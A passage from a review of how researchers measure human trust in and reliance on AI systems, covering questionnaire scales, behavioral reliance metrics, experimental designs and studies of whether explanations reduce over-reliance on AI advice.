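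A high alpha is weak evidence that the scale measures one thing. Suppose the seven trust items all correlate at 0.7 with one another, as do the five distrust items, but the two groups are uncorrelated. Of the 66 pairs of items, 31 are within a group, so the average correlation is 31 × 0.7 ÷ 66, or 0.33. Alpha is then 0.85, which most researchers would call good, even though the scale measures two unrelated things.

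Reporting both averages seems safest whichever theory is right, because readers can combine them but can't recover them from a single score.

### Shorter scales and scales for language models

McGrath and colleagues also wanted a questionnaire short enough to use repeatedly during a task. They chose three of Jian's items, which ask how confident people are in the system, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two experiments with 362 people in total, scores on the short scale varied with a fictional assistant's performance and fairness, much as scores on the full scale did.

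Two of these three items are plainly about confidence, so the short scale has a clearer meaning than the long one. But it has no distrust items, so researchers who use it can't tell suspicion from a lack of opinion.

Other researchers have written new scales for language models because people hold conversations with them and may become attached to them. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) first tested eight items on simulated answers from GPT-4 and then surveyed 1,000 Americans. They analyzed the answers of the 521 who had used a language model and kept six items, in two groups they called closeness and reliance.

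They dropped two items because each was related to both groups. One was about feeling at ease with language models and the other was about the models' competence, so the scale lost the items closest to comfort and confidence. They kept "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts", which describes effort, not trust in any of the three senses. People might work hard on their prompts because they don't expect good answers otherwise.

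Another item that stayed was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Agreeing with it raises a person's trust score, even though its second half expresses unwillingness to delegate. De Duro and colleagues suggest that people may have responded only to the first half.

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item scale and tested it on 934 people. The scale's three parts cover the AI's capability, its warmth and social skill, and its transparency. The transparency items are conditional, for example "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs."

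Someone can agree strongly with that statement because they don't trust AI now. Suppose a skeptic averages 2 out of 5 on capability, 2 on warmth and 5 on transparency, for an overall score of 3. An enthusiast who sees no need for explanations might average 4, 3 and 1, for an overall score of 2.67, so the skeptic would count as more trusting.

Lai and colleagues' data suggest that this is a problem. After controlling for the other two parts of the scale, they found that people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. They acknowledge that the conditionally worded items may work differently from the others. This wording also makes the scale unsuitable for testing whether transparency increases trust, because the scale already counts people's belief that it would as part of their trust.

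Researchers disagree about how many parts trust in language models has:

- *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents an eight-item scale with one factor.
- De Duro and colleagues have two factors.
- Lai and colleagues have three.
- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four: affective trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

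These results don't necessarily conflict, because factor analysis can only group the items researchers included, so a scale with no questions about warmth can't produce a warmth factor.

Researchers also use judgment in deciding whether to merge two highly correlated factors. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) describes an 11-item scale on which benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them into "human-like trust". De Duro and colleagues kept closeness and reliance separate despite a correlation of 0.94, partly because cognitive flexibility was related to reliance but not to closeness. However, its correlation with reliance was very weak (0.07).

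Most of these scales measure trust in language models in general, but people's trust often depends on the task. Lai and colleagues also interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, and many were happy to use AI for drafts or fiction but doubted it on news and specialized subjects. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students rated their trust separately for tasks such as coding, proofreading and summarizing. However, the paper's "trust dimensions" also include ease of use and reputation, which might influence trust but aren't trust in any of the three senses.

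### Whether a higher score is good news

Miller's complaint that researchers count any rise in trust as a success applies to all of these scales. A score of 5 out of 7 is too high for the chatbot that calls the sky brown, and may be too low for an excellent diagnostic model. The questionnaire can't show whether a score is too high or too low, because it measures only the person's attitude.

This is more a problem with how researchers use the scales than with the scales themselves. As the videos showed, scores on Jian's scale fall sharply when the AI is obviously bad. Researchers could vary the model's quality, as Miller recommends, by giving people a good model and a bad one, adding the same explanation to both, and checking whether trust rises for the good one and falls for the bad one. Still, few real models fail as obviously as the bad chatbot, and a scale that detects an absurd error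 might miss the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy.

Hoffman and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure trust once, after people finish a task, though it can change during the task. For example, a user might start out cautious, trust an image classifier after a good explanation, lose that trust when it makes a mistake no human would make, and slowly regain it. A questionnaire at the end would record only the last stage. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking at several points.

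### Whether people act as they say

Another common objection is that people's reports may not match their behavior. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Evidence that trust scores predict behavior often comes from other questionnaires. In McGrath and colleagues' first two experiments, statistical models that included scores on Jian's scale explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use an AI system. But people had only read a short description of the system. They also reported their intentions right after rating their trust, so they may have just wanted their answers to be consistent. McGrath and colleagues recognize that intentions are a limited substitute for behavior.

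A questionnaire can still be accurate when its answers don't match people's behavior. On Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude that influences reliance without determining it, so some mismatch is expected. Behavior can also mislead. Someone who watched the overworked benefits clerk accept every decision might conclude that he trusts the system, and a questionnaire could correct that mistake.

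Attitudes also matter because they affect whether people adopt a system. A hospital choosing software can't yet observe how its radiologists will use it, but it can ask what they think after a demonstration. If they distrust it, they may refuse to use it, however accurate it is. Miller adds that nobody would want an explanation method that made people rely on a model more while feeling that they didn't trust it. Ideally, people's stated trust would match their behavior, so Miller suggests measuring both.

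### Why findings on transparency conflict

Some studies find that transparency increases trust and others find that it doesn't. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is partly because researchers use "trust" for both an attitude and a behavior. They illustrate this with two experiments from 2019.

Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model. Heat maps of important words and examples of similar reviews increased trust, which Lai and Tan defined as the share of the model's predictions that people followed. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. This improved their understanding but didn't affect their trust, which Cheng and colleagues measured with a questionnaire.

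The results of the two experiments are compatible, though someone reviewing the literature might count the first as evidence that transparency increases trust and the second as evidence that it doesn't. Explanations could lead people to follow a model more often without changing their opinion of it, for example by drawing their attention to a suspicious phrase in a review.

This explanation of the conflict is plausible, but two experiments can't establish it. The experiments also differed in their tasks and what they showed people, and either difference could account for the results. Scharowski and colleagues call the examples illustrative and recommend a systematic review of how researchers measure trust. Measuring attitude and behavior in the same experiment, with the same explanations, would test this more directly.

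Separating attitude from behavior would resolve only some of the conflicts between studies. Two questionnaire studies can still conflict because one measures whether people find the model reliable and the other measures whether they find it easy to follow.

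## Measuring trust by watching what people do

Researchers can give people a decision to make, let a model advise them, and record what they do, rather than asking whether they trust the model. This measures reliance. Whether it is also evidence of trust depends on what the researchers record and what else could have caused the same behavior.

### The main measures

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the model's. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) lists it as one of the most common measures of trust in machine learning, along with people's own ratings. But two good radiologists will agree about most scans even if they have never met, so a high agreement rate might only mean that the person and the model are both competent.

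Researchers can tell whether a model's advice changed a person's answer or merely matched it by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. In their speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues recorded both the switch rate and how often people's final answers matched the model's.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure deviation instead of agreement, which is the distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used deviation for apartment prices. It has the same weakness as the agreement rate. Someone who guesses $990,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and keeps their guess has a deviation of only $10,000, even though the model didn't influence them.

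Weight of advice corrects for this, because it depends on how far people move from their first estimate towards the prediction. The person who keeps their first estimate scores 0. But the measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the prediction, and unstable if the two are close. If the prediction is $1,000,000, for example, someone who moves from $990,000 to $1,010,000 scores 2. The usual formula also ignores direction, so someone who drops from $800,000 to $700,000 scores 0.5, the same as someone who rises from $800,000 to $900,000.

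Unlike all of these measures, the trust fall game has people decide whether to rely on a model's answer before they see it. Miller explains that the name comes from the exercise in which a person falls backwards and relies on others to catch them. Players first watch or use a model long enough to form an opinion of it, then choose whether to rely on its answer to a new problem or solve the problem themselves.

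| Measure | Closest sense of trust | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Confidence, weakly | The person might have given the same answer anyway |
| Switch rate | Confidence in the model compared with oneself | A person with no idea of the answer may switch to a model they also doubt |
| Deviation | Confidence, weakly | The person's first estimate might have been close already |
| Weight of advice | Confidence in the model compared with oneself | Unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice |
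| Handing over before seeing the answer | Willingness to delegate | Handing over may simply save work |

These measures don't capture comfort, since people can follow a model while feeling uneasy about it. Switching to the model's answer also isn't delegation, because the person still makes the final decision.

### Why following more isn't better

Suppose a model labels 20 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and 16 of its labels are right. Ana follows all 20 and scores 80%. Ben follows 14 of the 16 right labels and one of the four wrong ones. There are only two options, so he is right about the three reviews where he rejects a wrong label. He agrees with the model only 75% of the time, but he scores 85%.

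A researcher who took agreement as a measure of trust, and more trust as success, would prefer Ana's behavior. The researcher also couldn't use the agreement rate to tell Ben from people who do much worse. Someone who agrees with the model 15 times could score anywhere from 55%, if they follow all four wrong labels, to 95%, if they follow none.

*Misplaced Trust* found that information about a system's training data, design or performance made people follow its recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Measuring only how often people agreed with the system would have suggested that the information increased trust, without showing that some of the increase was harmful.

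Ben's reliance on the model is more appropriate than Ana's, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this.

### Accepting good advice and resisting bad advice

One way to measure trust is to count how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that these counts include cases where the model only confirmed what the person already thought. Ben followed one wrong label, for example, but the model didn't mislead him if he already thought the same before he saw it.

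They therefore record a first answer and leave out every case where it matches the advice. Two rates remain:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the model was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the model was wrong.

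To apply these to Ana and Ben, suppose they gave the same first answers. Both disagreed with six of the model's 16 right labels and three of its four wrong ones, so each would have scored 65% without the model.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 20 of 20 (100%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Switch rate | 9 of 9 (100%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 of 3 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
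| Final accuracy | 16 of 20 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Ben could still improve by accepting more good advice. Relative self-reliance is also hard to measure in practice. In the table, it depends on only three reviews. A good model makes few mistakes, and people will have got some of those cases wrong on their own, so researchers may have little data on how well people resist bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the cases in their experiment. Their model was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they picked 16 reviews so that it got half of them wrong. They analyzed the answers of 199 people, who earned an extra 12 cents for each right answer. Some saw only the model's label, while others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

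Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it (p = 0.54). Average ratings of trust in the model were almost identical, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it on a 7-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behavior.

Self-reliance didn't fall significantly with the highlighting, but the estimate is imprecise enough that it could really have fallen by about ten percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the highlighting didn't just make people follow the model more often. The model was also right on only 50% of the reviews chosen for the study, which is much lower than its usual accuracy and slightly lower than people scored alone. The low rate of accepting advice therefore isn't good evidence of how people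 would treat the model in normal use.

Combining the two rates into one score can make people's reliance seem more appropriate even when they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose someone follows each of the 20 labels with a probability of 50%, regardless of whether it is right. On average, they will respond appropriately to 10 of them. If they start following 70% of labels, still at random, the average rises to 12.4, but only because most of the labels are right.

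Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI that combines several types of data. Explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. There was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

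The rates at which people accept good advice and resist bad advice can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples accepted good advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered. They also resisted bad advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

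A model's errors sometimes follow no pattern that a person could notice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy is then to always follow the model if it is more accurate than the person, and never to follow it if it is less accurate. Ana's policy would be reasonable in that case, despite her score of zero for self-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 cases right and a person working with it gets 80. The person would have done better by following the model every time, which suggests they relied on it too little. But if 12 of their 20 errors came from following wrong advice and 8 from rejecting right advice, then by the usual count, the main problem was relying on it too much.

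Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the model from whether they choose the right cases. They define a person's reliance level as

*P(final answer = model's answer | first answer ≠ model's answer)*

which is the switch rate expressed as a probability. They then compare the person with an ideal chooser, who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the model are to be right in each kind of case. This requires four scores:

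- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the model and always keeping one's first answer.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal chooser's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best the ideal chooser could do if forced to follow the model as often as the person did.
- The *actual score* is what the person achieved.

The person's losses are then

*reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)*

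*discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)*

For example, suppose a radiologist and a model disagree about 100 scans. The model is right about 48 of the 60 sharp scans but only 12 of the 40 blurry ones, and the radiologist is right about the rest. The baseline is to always follow the model, which gets 60 scans right. The ideal chooser follows the model on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurry ones, which gets 48 + 28 = 76 right.

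The radiologist follows the model on 50 sharp scans and 20 blurry ones, and gets 62 right. An ideal chooser who also had to follow the model 70 times would follow it on all 60 sharp scans and 10 blurry ones, and would get 72 right. Her reliance loss is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%. Persuading her to trust the model a little less would address only the smaller loss. She would gain more from learning that the model does badly on blurry scans.

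Guo and colleagues define "over-reliance" as following a model more often than the ideal chooser would, not as following it in a case where it is wrong. This radiologist over-relies on the model in their sense because her reliance level is 70% and the ideal is 60%.

They reanalyzed three experiments:

- In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal chooser would have gained little by consulting both. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.
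- In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with a model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the model. People did follow it too often, but this cost them very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.
- Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the model's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

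The second result changes what designers should try next. A general warning to be more skeptical would hardly have helped people, but showing them which kinds of questions the model gets wrong might have.

However, the ideal chooser is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, because researchers can't observe how often the model is right about cases just like each one. The main analysis treats the ideal chooser as knowing the right answer in each case, which probably exaggerates discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions when they grouped similar cases. Their method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the model's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value in between.

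### What an experiment needs

These metrics describe how well people use a model's advice. To find out whether an explanation improves their trust, Miller argues that an experiment must meet four requirements:

- *Task performance.* People do something with a measurable result.
- *Risk.* They lose something if they trust a bad model or distrust a good one, and they know this.
- *Reliance.* They have a real choice about whether to rely on the model.
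- *Manipulated trustworthiness.* Researchers deliberately vary how good the model is.

The reliance requirement applies only to demonstrated trust, but Miller thinks questionnaire studies also need to meet the other three. The last requirement follows from the definition of warranted trust, and researchers can meet it by adding random errors to a good model's answers.

In a *within-subject* design, each person tries two models, one better than the other, without being told which is which. They also see either an explanation of each model or the alternative that researchers are comparing it with. They then choose which model should do each of several new tasks, before seeing either model's answers. If one type of explanation leads people to choose the better model more often, it has helped them recognize which model deserves their trust. Miller takes this design from Huber and colleagues'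 study of explanations for AI agents.

In a *between-subject* design, each person sees only one model, good or bad, and chooses between handing over each task and doing it themselves. Suppose researchers test two explanations this way and find that people hand over these shares of tasks:

| | Good model | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% |
| Explanation X | 75% | 55% |
| Explanation Y | 70% | 20% |

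Explanation X raises delegation to both models by 15 percentage points, so it is persuasive but doesn't help people tell the models apart. Explanation Y widens the gap in delegation between the models from 20 percentage points to 50. Researchers who had tested only the good model would have preferred X.

A between-subject design prevents experience with one model from affecting how people see the next, while a within-subject design lets people say afterwards what difference they noticed between the models.

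Researchers can also use a single model and vary whether its individual answers are right. Miller describes a trust score by Schmidt and Biessmann that takes the amount of information a person's answers share with the model's answers and divides it by the amount they share with the correct answers. A score of 1 is meant to indicate perfect calibration, a higher score too much trust, and a lower score too little.

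Miller objects that this measures agreement, not reliance. The measure also seems to penalize people for being more accurate than the model. If genuine and fake reviews are equally common and errors are spread evenly between them, Ana scores about 3.6 and Ben about 0.5. Ben would count as too distrustful, even though he does better than the model by disagreeing with it. Someone who got every review right would score even lower, about 0.3.

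Risk is hard to create in a laboratory because participants can go home whatever happens. Miller suggests small bonuses or games with points, and says people can care about both. In one of Miller's experiments, participants set up their own leaderboard, and some asked to play again without pay to improve their position. But a person who risks 10 cents on a model might not risk a patient's health on it, and Miller warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from low-stakes experiments.

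### Other reasons to follow a model

Even a well-designed test of reliance might not measure trust. People may follow a model because they are short of time, are bored, have no alternative, or expect blame if they overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone might also follow a bank adviser they don't trust because they decide the advice is still their best option. Someone could also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice.

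Some evidence suggests that attitudes and behavior are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Stated willingness accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Some of the remaining 82% is probably measurement error, so this doesn't show that the remainder is unrelated to trust.

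Effort is a particular problem for the trust fall game. In the between-subject design, handing over a task is less work than doing it, so a lazy participant will seem trusting. The within-subject design handles this better, because choosing one model takes no more effort than choosing the other. A participant who doesn't care may choose at random, which would make a real preference harder to detect but wouldn't create a false one.

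Randomly assigning people to explanations also helps, because each group should then contain about the same number of lazy people, so laziness alone can't explain a difference between groups. Laziness could still matter if the explanations affect how much work people do. For instance, a long explanation might tire people and make them more willing to hand over the next task.

The objection is therefore strongest against inferring how much a particular person trusts a model from how often they follow it, and weaker against comparing groups in a controlled experiment. Researchers can test for other causes by varying the time limit or the reward for accuracy, and by also asking people how much they trust the model. Miller describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues that combined questionnaires with a choice to rely on an agent. With both measures, the researchers could estimate how much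 of the effect of the agent's reliability on people's behavior was due to changes in their stated trust.

For some purposes, the cause of the behavior doesn't matter. To estimate how many wrong diagnoses will reach patients, a hospital needs to know how often doctors follow the software when it is wrong, whether from trust or exhaustion. But to fix the problem, it needs to know the cause, because doctors who trust the software too much might be helped by evidence of its mistakes, while exhausted doctors need fewer scans to read.

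### What studies measure now

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used behavioral measures of appropriate reliance. Many of the studies used several measures:

| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
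| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

These figures show that researchers who study appropriate reliance haven't settled on one way to measure it. The review left out studies that measured only trust, agreement or accuracy, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common behavioral measures are in research on trust generally.

Accuracy after initial disagreement is the share of disagreements that end with the right answer, which is 67% for Ana and 78% for Ben. This share also determines whether a human supervisor reduces a model's errors. Ana and Ben each initially made six mistakes that the model avoided, and it made three that they avoided. To beat the model, each therefore needs to settle more than six of the nine disagreements (67%) correctly, which only Ben does.

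Even measures with the same name can differ. If over-reliance means the share of wrong advice that people follow, Ana's rate is 100%, because she followed all four of the model's wrong labels. The formula in the review's appendix instead divides the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements, which gives Ana 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. A reader who compared over-reliance rates from two papers without checking the formulas could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

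In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Most of the newer measures require this, but it may change the behavior researchers want to observe. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, participants' reliance loss was different when they answered first. Radiologists in a hospital might never write down their own reading before looking at the software's.

The participants and systems also often differed from those in real use. In 20 of the studies, most or all participants were novices, and seven studies simulated the AI. Most studies observed people only briefly, so they offer little evidence of how reliance changes over months of use.

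Raees and Papangelis add that most of the measures assume each case has a right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice. Neither assumption fits chatbots well. A person might use two paragraphs of a chatbot's draft, rewrite a third and delete the rest. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Without one, researchers can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

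### Outside the laboratory

Researchers can avoid artificial tasks by studying records of real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers and users' replies to them. The conversations came from two collections, one of chats people had shared publicly and one of chats people had agreed to contribute to research.

A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", and as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. They counted a reply as accepting if the user carried on without doing either.

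Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers overall, but about 71% or more in the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable replies. Conversations that began with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) were more likely to fall in that tenth than those that began with a request for help with writing (5.2%).

People in the study were pursuing their own goals and nobody had asked them to judge the AI, conditions that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. But the study can't show whether they relied on the answers appropriately, because Biswas and Lin didn't record which answers were right. A checking rate of 28.7% could therefore be far too high or far too low.

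A user who accepts an answer in the conversation also doesn't necessarily trust it. They might look the claim up elsewhere, find that it is true and continue without mentioning that they checked. The records don't include clicks on links or searches in other windows. Only 1.33% of the answers included a written web address, so users often had nothing to click, although 31.9% of the answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority.

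The study also leaves out answers that received no reply, including the last one in a conversation. Those may matter most, because people often stop asking once they have something they can use. Others stop because they have given up on the chatbot, and the records look the same in both cases.

The language model's sorting is also uncertain. One person agreed with 89% of the 200 "checking" labels they reviewed and 92% of the 200 "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed, so the true rate of checking and challenging could be higher.

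Miller argues that field studies can measure how explanations affect trust only if researchers can vary the model's trustworthiness. One compromise is to plant mistakes in otherwise ordinary work, as Anthropic did when it showed dangerous commands to people testing Claude Code. Researchers then know which advice people should have rejected.

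## What explanations change: stated trust, reliance and the quality of decisions

Adding an explanation to a model's output can affect how much people say they trust the model, how often they follow it, and how good their decisions are. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured stated trust and the quality of decisions, and found that they don't always improve together.

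In one of their experiments, 102 people looked at photos of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Eighteen of them worked alone, 19 also saw an AI's answer, and 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation. The researchers simulated the AI's answers and made them wrong for a quarter of the meals.

People who saw explanations gave the AI better ratings and were right more often:

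| | AI's answer only | Answer with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| Feeling that they understood how it made its recommendation (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 3.78 |
| Right answers | 68% | 74% |

People who worked alone were right 46% of the time, so the AI helped a great deal even without explanations. But people who saw explanations did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The explanations may have helped them judge the AI's answers, or may just have led them to follow it more often. Either would have raised their score, because the AI was much better at the task.

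The benefit is also less certain than it looks from the p-values (0.0008 for trust and 0.02 for accuracy). Only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations, and the accuracy test seems to treat the 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical design and got the same main results.

Each of the 65 people saw two kinds of explanation. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized, while example-based ones showed photos of four meals it treated as similar.

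| | Rule-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Since there were only two possible answers, this means that people followed the AI's mistakes 52% of the time with rule-based explanations and 37% with example-based ones. People trusted the AI more with rule-based explanations, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes.

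Overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem. The AI was right three times out of four, so the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 73% with rule-based explanations and 74% with example-based ones.

The photos may have made mistakes easier to notice. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, people could compare the churros with the photos it had classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to assess, so people followed the AI without assessing them.

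### Predicting the AI's answers

Researchers often test explanations by having people predict a model's output, as Chromik and colleagues did with loans. Buçinca and colleagues ran this kind of test with 183 other people, using the same meals and the same two kinds of explanation. This time, participants learned whether each meal was above the fat threshold and predicted the AI's decision.

The trust ranking was the reverse of the one in the first experiment. People gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.55 with example-based explanations and 3.40 with rule-based ones, and 58% said they trusted it more with examples. They predicted its answers equally well with both (64%). When people made the decision themselves, however, the explanations were not equally informative and people did not trust examples more, so a researcher who ran only this test would have drawn the wrong conclusions about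 that setting.

One possible reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making their own decision. People in the prediction task found the rule-based explanations more mentally demanding (2.94 out of 5, compared with 2.79), which may have made them less appealing.

A small follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example-based explanations, as most people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more closely. The study is weak evidence, though, because the group was small and mostly graduate students.

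### Following the AI more, whether it is right or wrong

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can improve their decisions just by persuading them to follow the AI's advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suggested that this could account for many earlier studies in which explanations improved decisions. They listed eight studies in which the AI alone would have done better than people deciding with its help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%.

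For their own experiments, they chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people, many of whom failed the screening, leaving about 100 in each group. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence score. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the law questions.

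On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate with the AI's answer and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding highlights that supported the AI's answer made no significant difference, with people at 88% (p = 0.24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

Explanations changed people's decisions, but the effects largely cancelled out. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

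Average accuracy can stay the same even when over-reliance rises considerably. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right advice by two percentage points, which adds 0.84 correct answers on average. Acceptance of wrong advice would have to rise by 10.5 points to cancel this gain. In a task where following a wrong answer does more harm than following a right one does good, the same changes would leave people worse off.

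Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognize these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors may have made people rely on the AI less.

People also tended to rate the AI as more useful when it came with good explanations. On the law questions, 63% found its help useful when it gave arguments for one or two answers, depending on its confidence, compared with 45% when it gave only a confidence score. People were no more accurate with the arguments than with the score alone (p = 0.87).

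Recent experiments have found similar patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. The accuracy of their own decisions didn't meaningfully change.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people before they had help, after they saw an AI's answer, and after they also saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer. With the explanation it was 48.8%, although they had become more confident in their decisions. They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many of them could probably have done better by following it more.

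### Getting people to check

People may accept wrong advice because they don't examine the explanation that comes with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether making people think first would help. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carb replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

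Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Explanation after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
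| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with obstacles were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who had its advice without obstacles. The obstacles therefore seem to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad.

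The difference in stated trust was not significant. When identifying the ingredient, people who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, but not its right ones. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations caused the over-reliance.

Obstacles may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, obstacles raised people's accuracy in choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought. Among everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

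Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, took a different approach and tried to make checking easier. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer. Its expected benefit is then

*chance that the AI is wrong × reward for a right answer*

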